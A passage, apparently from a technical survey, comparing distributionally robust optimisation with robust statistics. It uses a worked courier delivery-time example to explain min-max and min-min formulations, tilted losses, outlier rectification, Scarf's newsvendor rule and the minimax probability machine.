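Adding every mixture of the two districts to the set does not change the answer. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) explain in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that the worst mixture of named groups is always as bad as the worst single group. The loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest group loss. With a quote of 20, the expected loss is 100 for every mixture.

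The answer also illustrates Wald's result that, under general conditions, a minimax solution is a Bayes solution for the least favourable prior. This prior assigns the probabilities that make the lowest achievable average loss as high as possible. If the firm knows that a share $p$ of its parcels goes to the remote district, its best quote has an expected loss of $400p(1-p)$. This loss is highest at $p = 1/2$, where the best quote is 20. The cautious firm therefore quotes 20, as if it knew that its parcels would split evenly.

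### What the guarantee costs and what it requires

DRO does not guarantee a low average loss. If the remote district's share stays at a fifth, the expected loss is 100 for a quote of 20 and only 64 for ERM's quote of 14. The robust quote does better only if the share rises above 35%. Duchi and Namkoong make the general point that when the shift is not the worst case, nothing ensures that the robust model will beat ERM.

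A smaller set gives a less cautious answer. Suppose the firm allows for any remote share from zero up to some maximum. For a maximum $m$ between 0 and 50%, the robust quote is $10 + 20m$:

| Highest remote share in the set | Quote | Guaranteed loss | Loss if the share is 20% | Loss if the share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 64 | 64 | 136 |
| 30% | 16 | 84 | 68 | 116 |
| 50% | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

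With a maximum of 30%, the firm gives up very little at the current share and gains a good deal if the district grows. But if the share reaches 50%, the loss is 116, more than the guaranteed 84, because the guarantee covers only distributions in the set. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that varying the size of the set traces out a nearly optimal trade-off between performance and robustness, and suggest using it to choose the size.

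Even with the right set of distributions, the learner needs enough data. The calculations above used each district's true distribution, but a real learner has only samples. Sagawa and colleagues trained a neural network on the Waterbirds photographs to minimise the worst-group loss. It correctly classified 100% of the training images in every group, but only 76.9% of new images in the worst group.

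One way to allow for sampling error is to enlarge the set. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) uses a set wide enough to contain the distribution behind the training sample with a chosen probability. That alone does not cover distribution shift. Duchi and Namkoong explain that a set meant only for sampling error can shrink as the sample grows, but a set meant for shift must keep its size. They also prove that large shifts can slow learning. Ordinarily the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. For some large uncertainty sets, no method can do better than roughly $1/n^{1/4}$, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many.

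The bound on test loss also depends on how well the optimiser works. If the optimiser fails to find the worst distribution, the computed bound is too low and the test loss may exceed it. If it finds the worst distribution but not the best model, the bound is valid but higher than necessary. Sagawa and colleagues prove that their training algorithm approaches the best value when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), but the proof does not cover neural networks.

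### When the test distribution is known

If the firm already knows next year's mix, it does not need a worst case. It can use importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{\tilde p(x)}{\bar p(x)},$$

where $\tilde p$ and $\bar p$ are the densities of the inputs in the test and training distributions. Kimura (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, notes that this gives statistical guarantees under suitable assumptions about the shift. The weights above depend only on the inputs, so they suit covariate shift.

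Suppose the district is the input and the firm knows that the remote share will fall from 20% to 10%. Each remote record gets a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and each nearby record a weight of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The weighted mean is 12 minutes, with an expected loss of 36. The robust quote of 20 would have an expected loss of 100, so knowing the test distribution greatly reduces the expected loss here. But the ratio can be hard to estimate. It becomes very large for inputs common in the test distribution but rare in training, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much earlier work assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that the learner knows it exactly.

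Duchi and Namkoong describe DRO as importance weighting without a known target. The weights come from the worst case instead of from data about the test distribution. Giving every group equal total weight does not always produce the robust answer. It does in the original example, where the quote is again 20, but only because the two districts are equally easy to predict. Suppose instead that remote deliveries take 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability. Equal weights still give a quote of 20, with a loss of 100 nearby and 200 in the remote district. The robust quote is 22.5, which has a loss of 156.25 in each district and corresponds to a weight of 62.5% on the remote district.

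Sagawa and colleagues found that the shortcut failed on MultiNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy in the worst group was 64.8% with equal group weights, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for DRO. They also prove that if the loss, the set of models and the uncertainty set are all convex (and meet some technical conditions), the robust model is one of the models that minimise the average loss under some fixed weighting. Finding that weighting is as hard as solving the DRO problem. Without convexity, such a weighting may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, the robust model has a worst loss of 0.6, but every weighting leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.0.

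### Choosing the set

The mathematics of DRO takes the uncertainty set as given. Duchi calls it "a modeling choice", and anyone who makes that choice is claiming that the test distribution will be in the set. A firm that sets the maximum remote share at 30% is forecasting that no more than 30% of its customers will be remote, which it could check against signed contracts or past growth.

Later methods often define the set as all distributions with given means and variances, or all those within some distance of the training data. Defining such a set takes little knowledge of the task, but the set can include shifts that will never happen. Sagawa and colleagues instead define groups from what they know about likely failures, such as a classifier that relies on the background of a bird photograph. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) likewise builds its set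 from the covariate and concept shifts the modeller expects in the task.

A set can also include distributions that differ from the firm's records in ways that don't affect the decision. Under squared loss, the expected loss of any quote depends only on the mean and variance of the delivery times. If half of all deliveries took 6 minutes and half took 22, the mean would be 14 and the variance 64, as in the firm's records. The two distributions have no delivery time in common, but every quote has the same expected loss under both. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) therefore measures the distance between distributions by how much they change the expected losses of the available decisions.

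Duchi and Namkoong consider how to choose the set an open question. In practice, they suggest splitting the available data into dissimilar parts, for example by label, and choosing the set that gives good results across them. This method assumes that future shifts will resemble the differences within the data, so it would not prepare the courier firm for a new city where deliveries take an hour.

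Choosing the two-district set also means assuming that the 30-minute records are correct. If they were typing errors, the robust quote of 20 would have a loss of 100 on every delivery, compared with 16 for ERM's quote.

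## How the two differ: who moves first, and which points gain weight

Robust statistics lowered the courier firm's quote to 10 minutes, while robust optimisation raised it to 20, although both are designed to protect against the worst an adversary can do. According to Blanchet and colleagues, they differ because the adversary moves before the learner chooses a model in robust statistics and afterwards in robust optimisation.

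### The order of moves

In the game that Blanchet and colleagues set up for robust statistics, the adversary begins by choosing a training distribution $\bar P$ from the set $\mathcal A(P_\star)$ of permitted corruptions of the clean distribution. The statistician then sees a sample $\hat P_n$ from $\bar P$ and applies a rule $\hat\theta$ that turns the sample into an estimate. The final loss depends on the clean distribution, because the model will face clean cases:

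$$\max_{\bar P \in \mathcal A(P_\star)} \; \min_{\hat\theta} \; \mathbb E_{\hat P_n \sim \bar P}\Big[\mathbb E_{P_\star}\big[\ell(\hat\theta(\hat P_n); x, y)\big]\Big].$$

This order favours the statistician, since the adversary has to foresee her reply. She also knows that the damage is finished and that it has a limit, so she can work backwards from the sample to the clean distributions that might lie behind it. Blanchet and colleagues call the set of these candidates the rectification set, $\mathcal R(\hat P_n)$. They suggest that she choose the model and the candidate together, so as to make the loss as low as possible:

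$$\min_\theta \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal R(\hat P_n)} \; \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

This min-min strategy is optimistic, but contaminated records that harm a model usually clash with the rest, so repairing them should make the data easier to fit.

In DRO the learner sees a clean sample and commits to a model. After seeing the model, the adversary picks a test distribution from the uncertainty set. The learner has no corruption to correct, and the adversary can defeat any optimistic assumption she makes about the test distribution. She therefore solves the min-max problem, in which a maximum replaces the inner minimum.

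In the two-district example, moving second helps the firm only if the adversary must send every parcel to one district. The firm's loss is then zero if it sees his choice before quoting and 100 if it has to quote first. If he may also mix the districts, he can split the parcels evenly, and the firm's lowest possible loss is 100 whether or not it sees the mix in advance. The order of moves alone is therefore not a reason for optimism.

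The formula for the first game supports the same conclusion. In its inner minimum, the statistician picks her rule after $P_\star$ is fixed. If constant rules are allowed, she can ignore the data and always answer with the best model for $P_\star$, so contamination does no harm. Blanchet and colleagues avoid this by using rules that first rectify the sample. A real statistician does not know the clean distribution, and one way to guess it is to take the candidate that is easiest to fit. They present this choice as a natural strategy for someone who moves second, but do not derive it from the game.

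### One set of weights, two answers

Both strategies can use the same set of distributions. For example, each of the ten delivery records can have a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1/8, with the weights summing to 1. ERM gives each record a weight of 1/10, so any record's weight can rise by up to a quarter or fall to zero.

This set makes sense as a rectification set. If a fifth of the training distribution is false, as in Huber's model with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and the sample matches that distribution exactly, then no record's probability under the clean distribution can exceed $0.1/0.8 = 1/8$. The set also makes sense as an uncertainty set, because it contains every future in which the remote district receives at most a quarter of the parcels.

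| Strategy | Weight on each 10 | Weight on each 30 | Quote | Expected squared loss under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-min | 1/8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| ERM | 1/10 | 1/10 | 14 | 64 |
| Min-max | 3/32 | 1/8 | 15 | 75 |

In the min-min problem, the eight short deliveries can take all the weight, so a quote of 10 has zero loss. In the min-max problem, the adversary puts as much weight as possible on the records with the highest loss. For any quote below 20, those are the two 30s, which reach the cap and together hold a quarter of the weight. The best quote against those weights is $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 30 = 15$.

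Jiang and Xie generalise this calculation in *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*. They cap each weight at $1/k$ and choose the most favourable weights, those that minimise the weighted loss. This leaves the average loss on the $k$ best-fitting records, and fitting a model by minimising that average is least trimmed squares, an established robust method. If the inner problem instead maximises over the weights under the same cap, the objective becomes the average loss on the $k$ worst-fitting records, which is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a standard objective in DRO.

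The min-min problem is usually harder to solve, because a maximum of convex functions is always convex but a minimum often is not, and an optimiser can get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the best one. *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization* (Jiang and Xie, 2024) treats this loss of convexity as the central difficulty of optimistic problems. For example, if the cap rises to 1/2, two records can carry all the weight. The min-max quote becomes 20, the same as for the two districts, but the min-min problem now has two perfect answers, 10 and 30, with worse quotes between them. This tie also shows the risk of making the rectification set too large, since a statistician who allows for too much contamination can dismiss good data as contaminated.

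Blanchet and colleagues describe a confidence interval that runs from the min-min value to the min-max value for the same set. With a suitable radius and a large sample, the interval contains the lowest achievable true risk with at least the chosen probability.

### The median as an optimistic estimate

Jiang and Xie recover many other robust estimators in the same way. Their route to the median, as Blanchet and colleagues report it, starts from squared loss and uses an unusual set of weights:

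$$\min_\theta \; \min_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^n w_i(\theta - z_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{w_i} = n^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the $i$-th record and every weight is positive. Setting all weights to $1/n$ satisfies the constraint and gives back the ordinary average. To find the best weights for a given $\theta$, apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i(\theta - z_i)^2\Big)\Big(\sum_i \frac{1}{w_i}\Big) \ge \Big(\sum_i |\theta - z_i|\Big)^2.$$

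The second factor is $n^2$, so the weighted loss cannot fall below the square of the average absolute error. The loss equals this bound when each weight is inversely proportional to the record's distance from $\theta$. Minimising the average absolute error over $\theta$ then gives the median. At a trial quote of 12 minutes, the short deliveries are 2 minutes away and the long ones 18, so each short delivery gets nine times the weight of a long one.

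These weights do not have to sum to one (at 12 minutes they sum to about 2.1), so they do not describe a probability distribution. The result shows that an optimistic problem can reproduce the median, but the constraint does not obviously describe how the data became corrupted. For some of the other estimators, the set of distributions changes with the model being considered.

Jiang and Xie are also less concerned with false data than the link to robust statistics suggests. They distinguish exogenous outliers, which come from faulty measurement or deliberate distortion, from endogenous outliers, which are scenarios where some decision has an enormous or infinite loss. In one example, a planner chooses a number $x \ge 1$, observes $\xi$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and must then find a $y$ between 0 and 10 with $|\xi|y \ge x$. If $x = 1$ and $\xi$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, no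 such $y$ exists and the loss is infinite. These endogenous outliers lie at the centre of the distribution, so a search for extreme values of $\xi$ would miss them.

Ordinary expected loss and DRO both give an infinite value in this example. The optimistic problem gives 3.05 because it moves all the probability away from the interval where the plan fails, but that interval has a true probability of about 8%. No adversary has moved first and corrupted the data here, so using the min-min approach means deciding to tolerate some failures. This may be reasonable for a planner who cannot avoid them.

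Jiang and Xie exclude exogenous outliers because, they argue, preprocessing can easily detect them. But in the experiments with Sever, several simpler filters missed the poisoned spam emails.

### A min-min estimator with an optimal error rate

Reproducing a known estimator is weaker evidence for a strategy than proving that the strategy works. Blanchet and colleagues supply such a proof for estimating a mean in $d$ dimensions, as a corollary of a theorem by Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt. The clean distribution must be subgaussian, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some standard deviation $\sigma$. The adversary may choose any training distribution within total-variation distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The rectification set contains the resilient distributions within total-variation distance

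$$\delta = 2\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2n}}\right)^2$$

of the sample, where $\eta$ controls the chance of failure. In large samples this radius is about $2\varepsilon$. The estimator minimises the expected squared distance over both the centre and the distribution in the set. With probability at least $1 - 3\eta$, its error is at most a constant times

$$\sigma\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)} + \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\eta)}{n}}\right).$$

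No estimator can improve on how this bound depends on $\varepsilon$, $d$ and $n$. The first term is the unavoidable effect of contamination, and the second is sampling error.

The theorem relies largely on resilience, the condition that deleting a small part of a distribution barely moves its mean. Suppose two resilient distributions share most of their mass. Each has a mean close to that of the shared part, so the two means are close to each other. Any resilient distribution near enough to the data therefore has roughly the right mean, whether or not it has the lowest loss. Optimism is safe in this setting because the clean distribution is assumed to be resilient. Blanchet and colleagues leave open whether min-min estimators are also optimal under other kinds of contamination, such as small errors in every record.

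### Moving outliers back

Reweighting can only remove a false record, whereas a rectification set can allow for its repair by including distributions in which the record has a different value. In *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) set the cost of moving a record from $z'$ to $z$ at $|z - z'|^r$. Their rectification set contains every distribution whose average transport cost from the sample is at most $\delta$.

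The exponent $r$ lies between 0 and 1, so the cost per minute falls as the distance grows. With $r = 1/2$, moving one record by 16 minutes costs 4, while moving sixteen records by 1 minute each costs 16. The statistician therefore reduces the loss at the lowest cost by moving a few records a long way and leaving the others alone. With $r = 2$, the long move would cost 256 and the sixteen short ones would still cost 16, so the statistician would move every record a little, including the good ones. In a simulated regression, the version with $r = 2$ pulled clean and false points towards each other and fitted the wrong line.

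For estimating a centre under absolute loss, Blanchet and colleagues prove that the best repair moves the record farthest from the current estimate all the way to the estimate, then the next farthest, and so on until the budget runs out. The last record moved may go only part of the way. With a budget of zero, the estimator is the median.

With $r = 1/2$, moving both 30s in the delivery records to 10 uses an average of $2\sqrt{20}/10 \approx 0.89$ per record, so a budget of 0.9 is enough, and the quote is 10. With a budget of 3.6, the statistician could just as well move all eight 10s to 30. The method does not determine the right budget, so Blanchet and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, comparing candidate values on held-out data.

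They tested the method on prices of US stock options from 2019 to 2021. An option gives the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, and its market price reflects how volatile traders expect the share to be. The task was to fit a smooth surface to the volatilities inferred from these prices. A financial data firm selected nearly 2,000 sets of option prices that contained serious outliers. On held-out options, the new method had a mean percentage error of 22.5%, compared with 29.4% for ordinary smoothing and 23.6% for removing outliers before smoothing. Its surfaces were also smoother, as they should be under financial theory. The gain over removing outliers first was small, but the held-out options came from the same contaminated sets, so part of the measured error came from outliers that no good surface should fit. The firm later applied the method to new data and could release 25%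 more surfaces than with its own system.

In a second test, the researchers multiplied a share of German index option prices by ten before training a neural network on them. The method reduced the average error only from 0.077 to 0.075 when 20% of the prices were corrupted, but from 0.168 to 0.141 when 40% were corrupted.

### Tilted losses: one parameter, both behaviours

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, put the two behaviours into a single objective with one extra parameter, the tilt $t$:

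$$\tilde R(t;\theta) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t\,\ell_i(\theta)}\right),$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average loss of ERM. As $t$ grows without limit it approaches the largest single loss, and as $t$ falls without limit it approaches the smallest.

The gradient shows what happens in between. It is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual losses, with weights

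$$w_i = \frac{e^{t\,\ell_i(\theta)}}{\sum_j e^{t\,\ell_j(\theta)}}.$$

A positive tilt gives more weight to examples with high losses, and a negative tilt gives them less. The best quotes for the delivery records under squared loss are as follows.

| Tilt $t$ | Share of weight on the two 30s | Quote (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.5% | 10.1 |
| −0.001 | 16% | 13.2 |
| 0 (ERM) | 20% | 14.0 |
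| 0.001 | 24% | 14.7 |
| 0.01 | 39% | 17.7 |
| towards infinity | 50% | 20.0 |

The values of $t$ are small because squared minutes are large numbers. Changing the sign of $t$ takes the firm from nearly ignoring the remote district to giving it a weight almost twice its share of the records.

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, show that a positive tilt is a form of DRO. The tilted loss equals

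$$\max_{q}\left\{\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i(\theta) - \frac1t\sum_i q_i\log(n q_i)\right\},$$

where $q$ ranges over all sets of weights that sum to one. The adversary can choose any weights, but he pays a penalty for moving away from equal weights, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For negative $t$ the same identity holds with a minimum in place of the maximum, and the penalty now restrains the statistician. Tilted ERM is thus a min-max problem on one side of zero and a min-min problem on the other.

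The tilted loss, too, is harder to minimise when $t$ is negative. If the individual losses are strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), so is the tilted loss for every positive $t$, but not necessarily for negative $t$. With $t = -0.02$, the courier firm's objective has a second local minimum near 30 minutes, where the eight short deliveries look like the outliers, and an optimiser that starts there will stay there. In the case studies by Li, Beirami and colleagues, training with the tilted loss took two to three times as long as ERM.

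A learner still has to choose the sign of the tilt. Li, Beirami and colleagues caution that suppressing outliers in regression may be wrong if there is reason to believe that they matter. In *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025) adapted the method to data that arrive one example at a time. The original formula fails on a single example because the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the plain loss. They tested their version on two tasks in which they knew what the unusual examples were. Regression with adversarial outliers calls for a negative tilt, and detecting a minority class calls for a positive one.

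*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) gives a rule for setting the size of a negative tilt from data. The tilt becomes more negative as the distance between the training and test distributions grows. But the rule assumes the training data are contaminated and the test data are clean. If the difference came from a growing remote district, the rule would give less weight to the customers who are about to become more common.

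### Pessimistic methods in robust statistics

The label "optimistic" fits Huber's theorem imperfectly, because the theorem is itself a minimax result, in which the statistician commits to a method first and the adversary then responds. Blanchet and colleagues use the same order when they define the best achievable error rate.

Robust statistics is pessimistic in how it chooses an estimator and optimistic in how that estimator treats the sample. The statistician chooses a rule before the data arrive, using a criterion as pessimistic as any in DRO, and she may well assume that the adversary knows the rule, as the designers of the spam attacks did. After the data arrive, she applies the rule to a particular sample, and it discounts records that fit badly. Huber's quote of 10.5 minutes, for instance, is a weighted mean in which each long delivery counts about a tenth as much as a short one. The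 two fields also share vocabulary. Kuhn and colleagues point out that Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" for methods that deal with outliers.

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, take the objection further. They call the min-min problem "antithetical" to a robust one, and complain that its supporters justify it by its resemblance to established estimators instead of deriving its protection from first principles. They instead form the set of all clean distributions that could have produced the observed data, given limits on contamination and sampling error, and prove that no smaller set offers the same guarantee of containing the true distribution. The learner then minimises the worst-case expected loss over this set.

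Without further assumptions, this gives the opposite of what a robust statistician wants. Suppose a fifth of the courier data may be false, ignore sampling error, and let every delivery take either 10 or 30 minutes. Remote deliveries could then make up anywhere from zero to 40% of the clean data, with 40% being the case where the adversary replaced long deliveries with short ones. The min-max quote is 18 minutes. If delivery times have no upper limit, every quote has an infinite worst-case loss, because the adversary may have hidden a few arbitrarily long deliveries.

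If we also assume that all deliveries truly take the same time, the only candidate left is 10 minutes, since a true time of 30 would require four fifths of the records to be false. The min-max quote is now 10. The learner is still pessimistic, but the outliers no longer affect the quote because no permitted clean distribution could have produced them.

Chan and colleagues study data that follow a known, single-peaked shape, such as the normal distribution, with an unknown centre. They prove that if the worst-case set contains only distributions of that shape, it is never wider than a confidence interval built around Huber's estimator. They conclude that DRO tends to emphasise large losses because it leaves the clean distribution unrestricted, which makes it impossible to tell a planted outlier from a genuine record.

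This objection weakens the claim that timing decides between min-min and min-max. A statistician who faces past contamination can use either, and with strong enough assumptions the two can agree. Timing still determines which distribution the learner should care about. It is the clean one if the data were already contaminated, and the shifted one if the shift comes after deployment. The timing argument also fits the usual methods, because most DRO methods leave the clean distribution unrestricted, while most robust estimators assume it rarely produces extreme values.

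### Contamination at test time

Huber's model need not describe the past. The firm's records could be accurate while a fifth of next year's parcels go somewhere unpredictable. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, study this case, in which the test distribution is $\tilde P = (1-\varepsilon)P_\star + \varepsilon H$ and the adversary chooses $H$ after the learner has chosen a model. The worst expected loss is

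$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb E_{P_\star}[\ell(\theta; x,y)] + \varepsilon\,\max_{x,y}\,\ell(\theta; x,y).$$

The contamination model comes from robust statistics, but here the right response is to prepare for the outliers. Trimming the training data would not help, because they contain no errors.

Chen and colleagues contrast this set, in which the adversary adds bad cases, with the reverse set, in which he removes easy ones. The reverse set contains every distribution $Q$ for which $P_\star = (1-\varepsilon)Q + \varepsilon H$ for some $H$, and its worst case is a CVaR. A total-variation set allows both changes. For the courier firm, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and delivery times between 10 and 30 minutes, the min-max quotes are:

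| What the adversary may do | Highest remote share | Quote (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove up to a fifth of the easy cases | 25% | 15.0 |
| Add a fifth of new cases | 36% | 17.2 |
| Both | 40% | 18.0 |

The reverse set gives the same answer, 15, as limiting the weights to at most 1/8, because the two sets are identical. Its members can be interpreted either as the clean distributions that Huber contamination could have turned into the records, or as the possible future distributions after some of the easy customers have left.

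If losses have no upper limit, the formula for added cases gives an infinite value. Chen and colleagues therefore use part of the data to learn a region that contains most of the clean distribution with a stated confidence. They allow contamination only within this region and separately bound the contribution from outside it. The term "credal", used for their theory and sets, comes from the study of imprecise probability, where a credal set is a collection of probability distributions that a person considers plausible. In tests on inventory planning, house prices and classifying online comments, the method performed better than standard DRO methods on new data and took less time to solve.

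### Errors and minorities in identical data

The hardest case is when the learner does not know whether the data are contaminated or the distribution will shift. Even if the firm had unlimited records and exactly a fifth of them showed 30 minutes, it could not tell whether those were typing errors or deliveries to a remote district that will receive half of next year's parcels.

Any rule that uses only the records must return the same quote $\theta$ in both cases. Its loss exceeds that of the best possible quote by $(\theta - 10)^2$ if the long entries are errors and by $(\theta - 20)^2$ if the district is growing. The larger of these is smallest at $\theta = 15$, where both are 25. No such rule can guarantee a smaller excess loss, however much data it has or however it treats outliers. Using trimming means guessing that the entries are errors, and using the two-district version of DRO means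 guessing that the district will grow.

Other columns in a dataset can help show whether an unusual record is an error. If both long deliveries have the same remote postcode, a typing error is less likely. But a statistical method can use that clue only by making an assumption, such as that errors do not cluster by district. Coordinated contamination violates this assumption, since an adversary can give false records a shared postcode too. A real minority can also look coordinated, as in Waterbirds, where the rarest photographs share an unusual combination of bird and background.

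Methods that address both outliers and distribution shift must decide which examples to discard as errors and which to protect. Li and colleagues study DRO when the training data contain outliers. *DORO* (2021) ignores the examples with the highest losses as likely errors, then protects against the worst of the rest. If a user expected a fifth of the courier records to be false, the method would discard both deliveries to the remote district before it began protecting anything.

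## Early methods: one learner, one kind of shift, stated in means and variances

Robust optimisation requires finding the worst case in the uncertainty set for each model the learner considers, and the set usually has infinitely many members. Early researchers avoided this search by choosing one kind of decision and one kind of disturbance for which they could derive the worst-case loss by hand. That left an ordinary minimisation, which existing software could often solve, but each new learner or disturbance needed a new derivation.

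### Scarf's newsvendor

The newsvendor in Scarf's 1958 paper, *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, must order stock before learning the demand $D$, and knows only its mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each unsold unit costs $c_o$ and each missed sale costs $c_u$. Compared with a seller who foresees demand, an order of $q$ units has an expected cost of

$$\frac{c_o+c_u}{2}\,\mathbb E|D-q| \;+\; \frac{c_o-c_u}{2}\,(q-\mu).$$

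Only $\mathbb E|D-q|$ depends on the shape of the distribution. The average size of an error cannot exceed its root mean square, so

$$\mathbb E|D-q| \le \sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}.$$

The two sides are equal when demand always lies the same distance from $q$. In the worst case, then, demand takes only two values, one on each side of the order. Minimising the bound over $q$ gives Scarf's rule,

$$q^* = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{c_u}{c_o}} - \sqrt{\frac{c_o}{c_u}}\right),$$

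with an expected cost of at most $\sigma\sqrt{c_o c_u}$. *The distribution free newsboy problem* (1993) contains a very compact proof of the rule and extends it to several products and to sellers who get a second chance to buy.

*A Note on the Inventory Management of High Risk Items* (Gallego, Katircioglu and Ramachandran, 2002) gives an example with $c_o = 75$ and $c_u = 110$. If mean demand is 100 units and the standard deviation is 30, Scarf's rule gives an order of 106 and guarantees an expected profit of 7,275 dollars. In the worst case, demand is 75 units with probability 59% and 136 with probability 41%. If demand is in fact normal, a seller who knew this would order 107 and expect to earn 7,848 dollars, 2 dollars more than with Scarf's order.

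Protection costs more when demand varies more. The rule is to order nothing whenever $\sigma/\mu$ exceeds $\sqrt{c_u/c_o}$, here about 1.21, as it does with a standard deviation of 200. A seller who assumed a lognormal distribution (one with a long right tail) would order 61 units. That order earns 1,806 dollars on average if the assumption holds and loses 3,302 in the worst case.

Gallego and colleagues also had weekly demand figures for a real semiconductor product, with a mean of 207 units and a standard deviation of 459. Nearly three quarters of the weeks had demand below 100, but demand could exceed 1,000. Under the recorded distribution, an order of 100 units would have earned 63 dollars a week. Assuming normally distributed demand leads to an order of 467 units, which would have lost 291 dollars a week. Scarf's rule uses only the mean and standard deviation of the recorded demand and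 again prescribes no order, which avoids the loss but also gives up the 63 dollars.

### The minimax probability machine

*Minimax Probability Machine*, by Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, applies the same two pieces of information to classification. The learner must find a linear boundary between two classes, knowing only each class's mean and covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair. The uncertainty set contains all pairs of class distributions with these means and covariances, and the learner chooses the boundary that minimises the highest possible error rate over this set.

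The inner maximum comes from a classical inequality. Take a class with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and a boundary $a\cdot x = b$ with the class mean on the correct side, where $a\cdot\mu < b$. Let $Z = a\cdot(x-\mu)$, which has mean zero and variance $s^2 = a^\top\Sigma a$. The classifier errs when $Z$ reaches $t = b - a\cdot\mu$. For any $u \ge 0$, an error makes $(Z+u)^2$ at least $(t+u)^2$, so

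$$\Pr(Z \ge t) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb E[(Z+u)^2]}{(t+u)^2} \;=\; \frac{s^2+u^2}{(t+u)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $u = s^2/t$, which gives

$$\Pr(Z\ge t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+d^2}, \qquad d = \frac{t}{s}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the class mean to the boundary in standard deviations. A distribution with two values reaches the bound, so no tighter bound is possible from the mean and covariance alone.

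Suppose the courier firm wants to tell from a delivery's duration whether the parcel went to the nearby or the remote district. Nearby deliveries now average 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 2, and remote ones average 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 8. The best boundary is the same number of standard deviations, $d$, from both means, because moving it towards either mean would raise the bound on that class's error rate. Solving $10 + 2d = 30 - 8d$ gives $d = 2$ and a boundary of 14 minutes. The error rate in each class is then at most $1/(1+2^2) = 20\%$. The nearby class would reach this rate if four fifths of its deliveries took 9 minutes and the rest took 14, counting a delivery on the boundary as an error. If both classes were normally distributed, the error rate in each would be 2.3%.

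With several features, the learner also has to choose the direction $a$. For classes with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, the problem becomes

$$\min_a \; \sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_1 a} + \sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_2 a} \quad\text{subject to}\quad a\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_2) = 1,$$

and $d$ is one divided by the minimum. This is a second-order cone program, a convex problem for which efficient solvers exist, and the computing cost is similar to that of a support vector machine.

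Lanckriet and colleagues also show that assuming the classes are normally distributed gives exactly the same boundary. Minimising the worst-case error over all distributions with the given moments therefore changes only the guaranteed error rate.

They tested the method on five standard datasets, averaging over 50 random splits into training and test data. On breast cancer records, the linear version guaranteed 84.4% accuracy and achieved 97.2%, compared with 92.6% for a linear support vector machine. On radar signals from the ionosphere, it achieved 85.4%, compared with 87.8% for the support vector machine. On diabetes records, it guaranteed only 31.2%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing, and achieved 73.8%. These results show that the classifier is competitive and its guarantee is loose, but they don't show how it performs under distribution shift, because the training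 and test data came from the same source.

The guarantee also assumed that the estimated means and covariances were exact. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) allowed for errors in both. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes their uncertainty set, in which each class mean may lie up to $\nu$ standard deviations from its estimate in any direction, and each covariance matrix may differ from its estimate by a limited amount. An error in the mean brings the boundary $\nu$ standard deviations closer. In the courier example, $\nu = 0.5$ reduces $d$ from 2 to 1.5 and raises the worst error rate from 20% to 31%. The calculation is the same whether the firm misjudged the means or the means moved after it collected the data, so this version also protects against a small shift.

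### Least squares with imprecise measurements

A second group of early methods set a limit on the error in the data without assigning probabilities to it. In linear regression, a matrix $X$ holds the inputs, with one row per example and one column per feature, and a vector $y$ holds the labels. Least squares chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise the residual norm $\|X\theta - y\|$, the square root of the sum of squared errors. *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data* (El Ghaoui and Lebret, 1997) lets an adversary change any entries of $X$ and $y$, provided that the squares of the changes sum to at most $\rho^2$.

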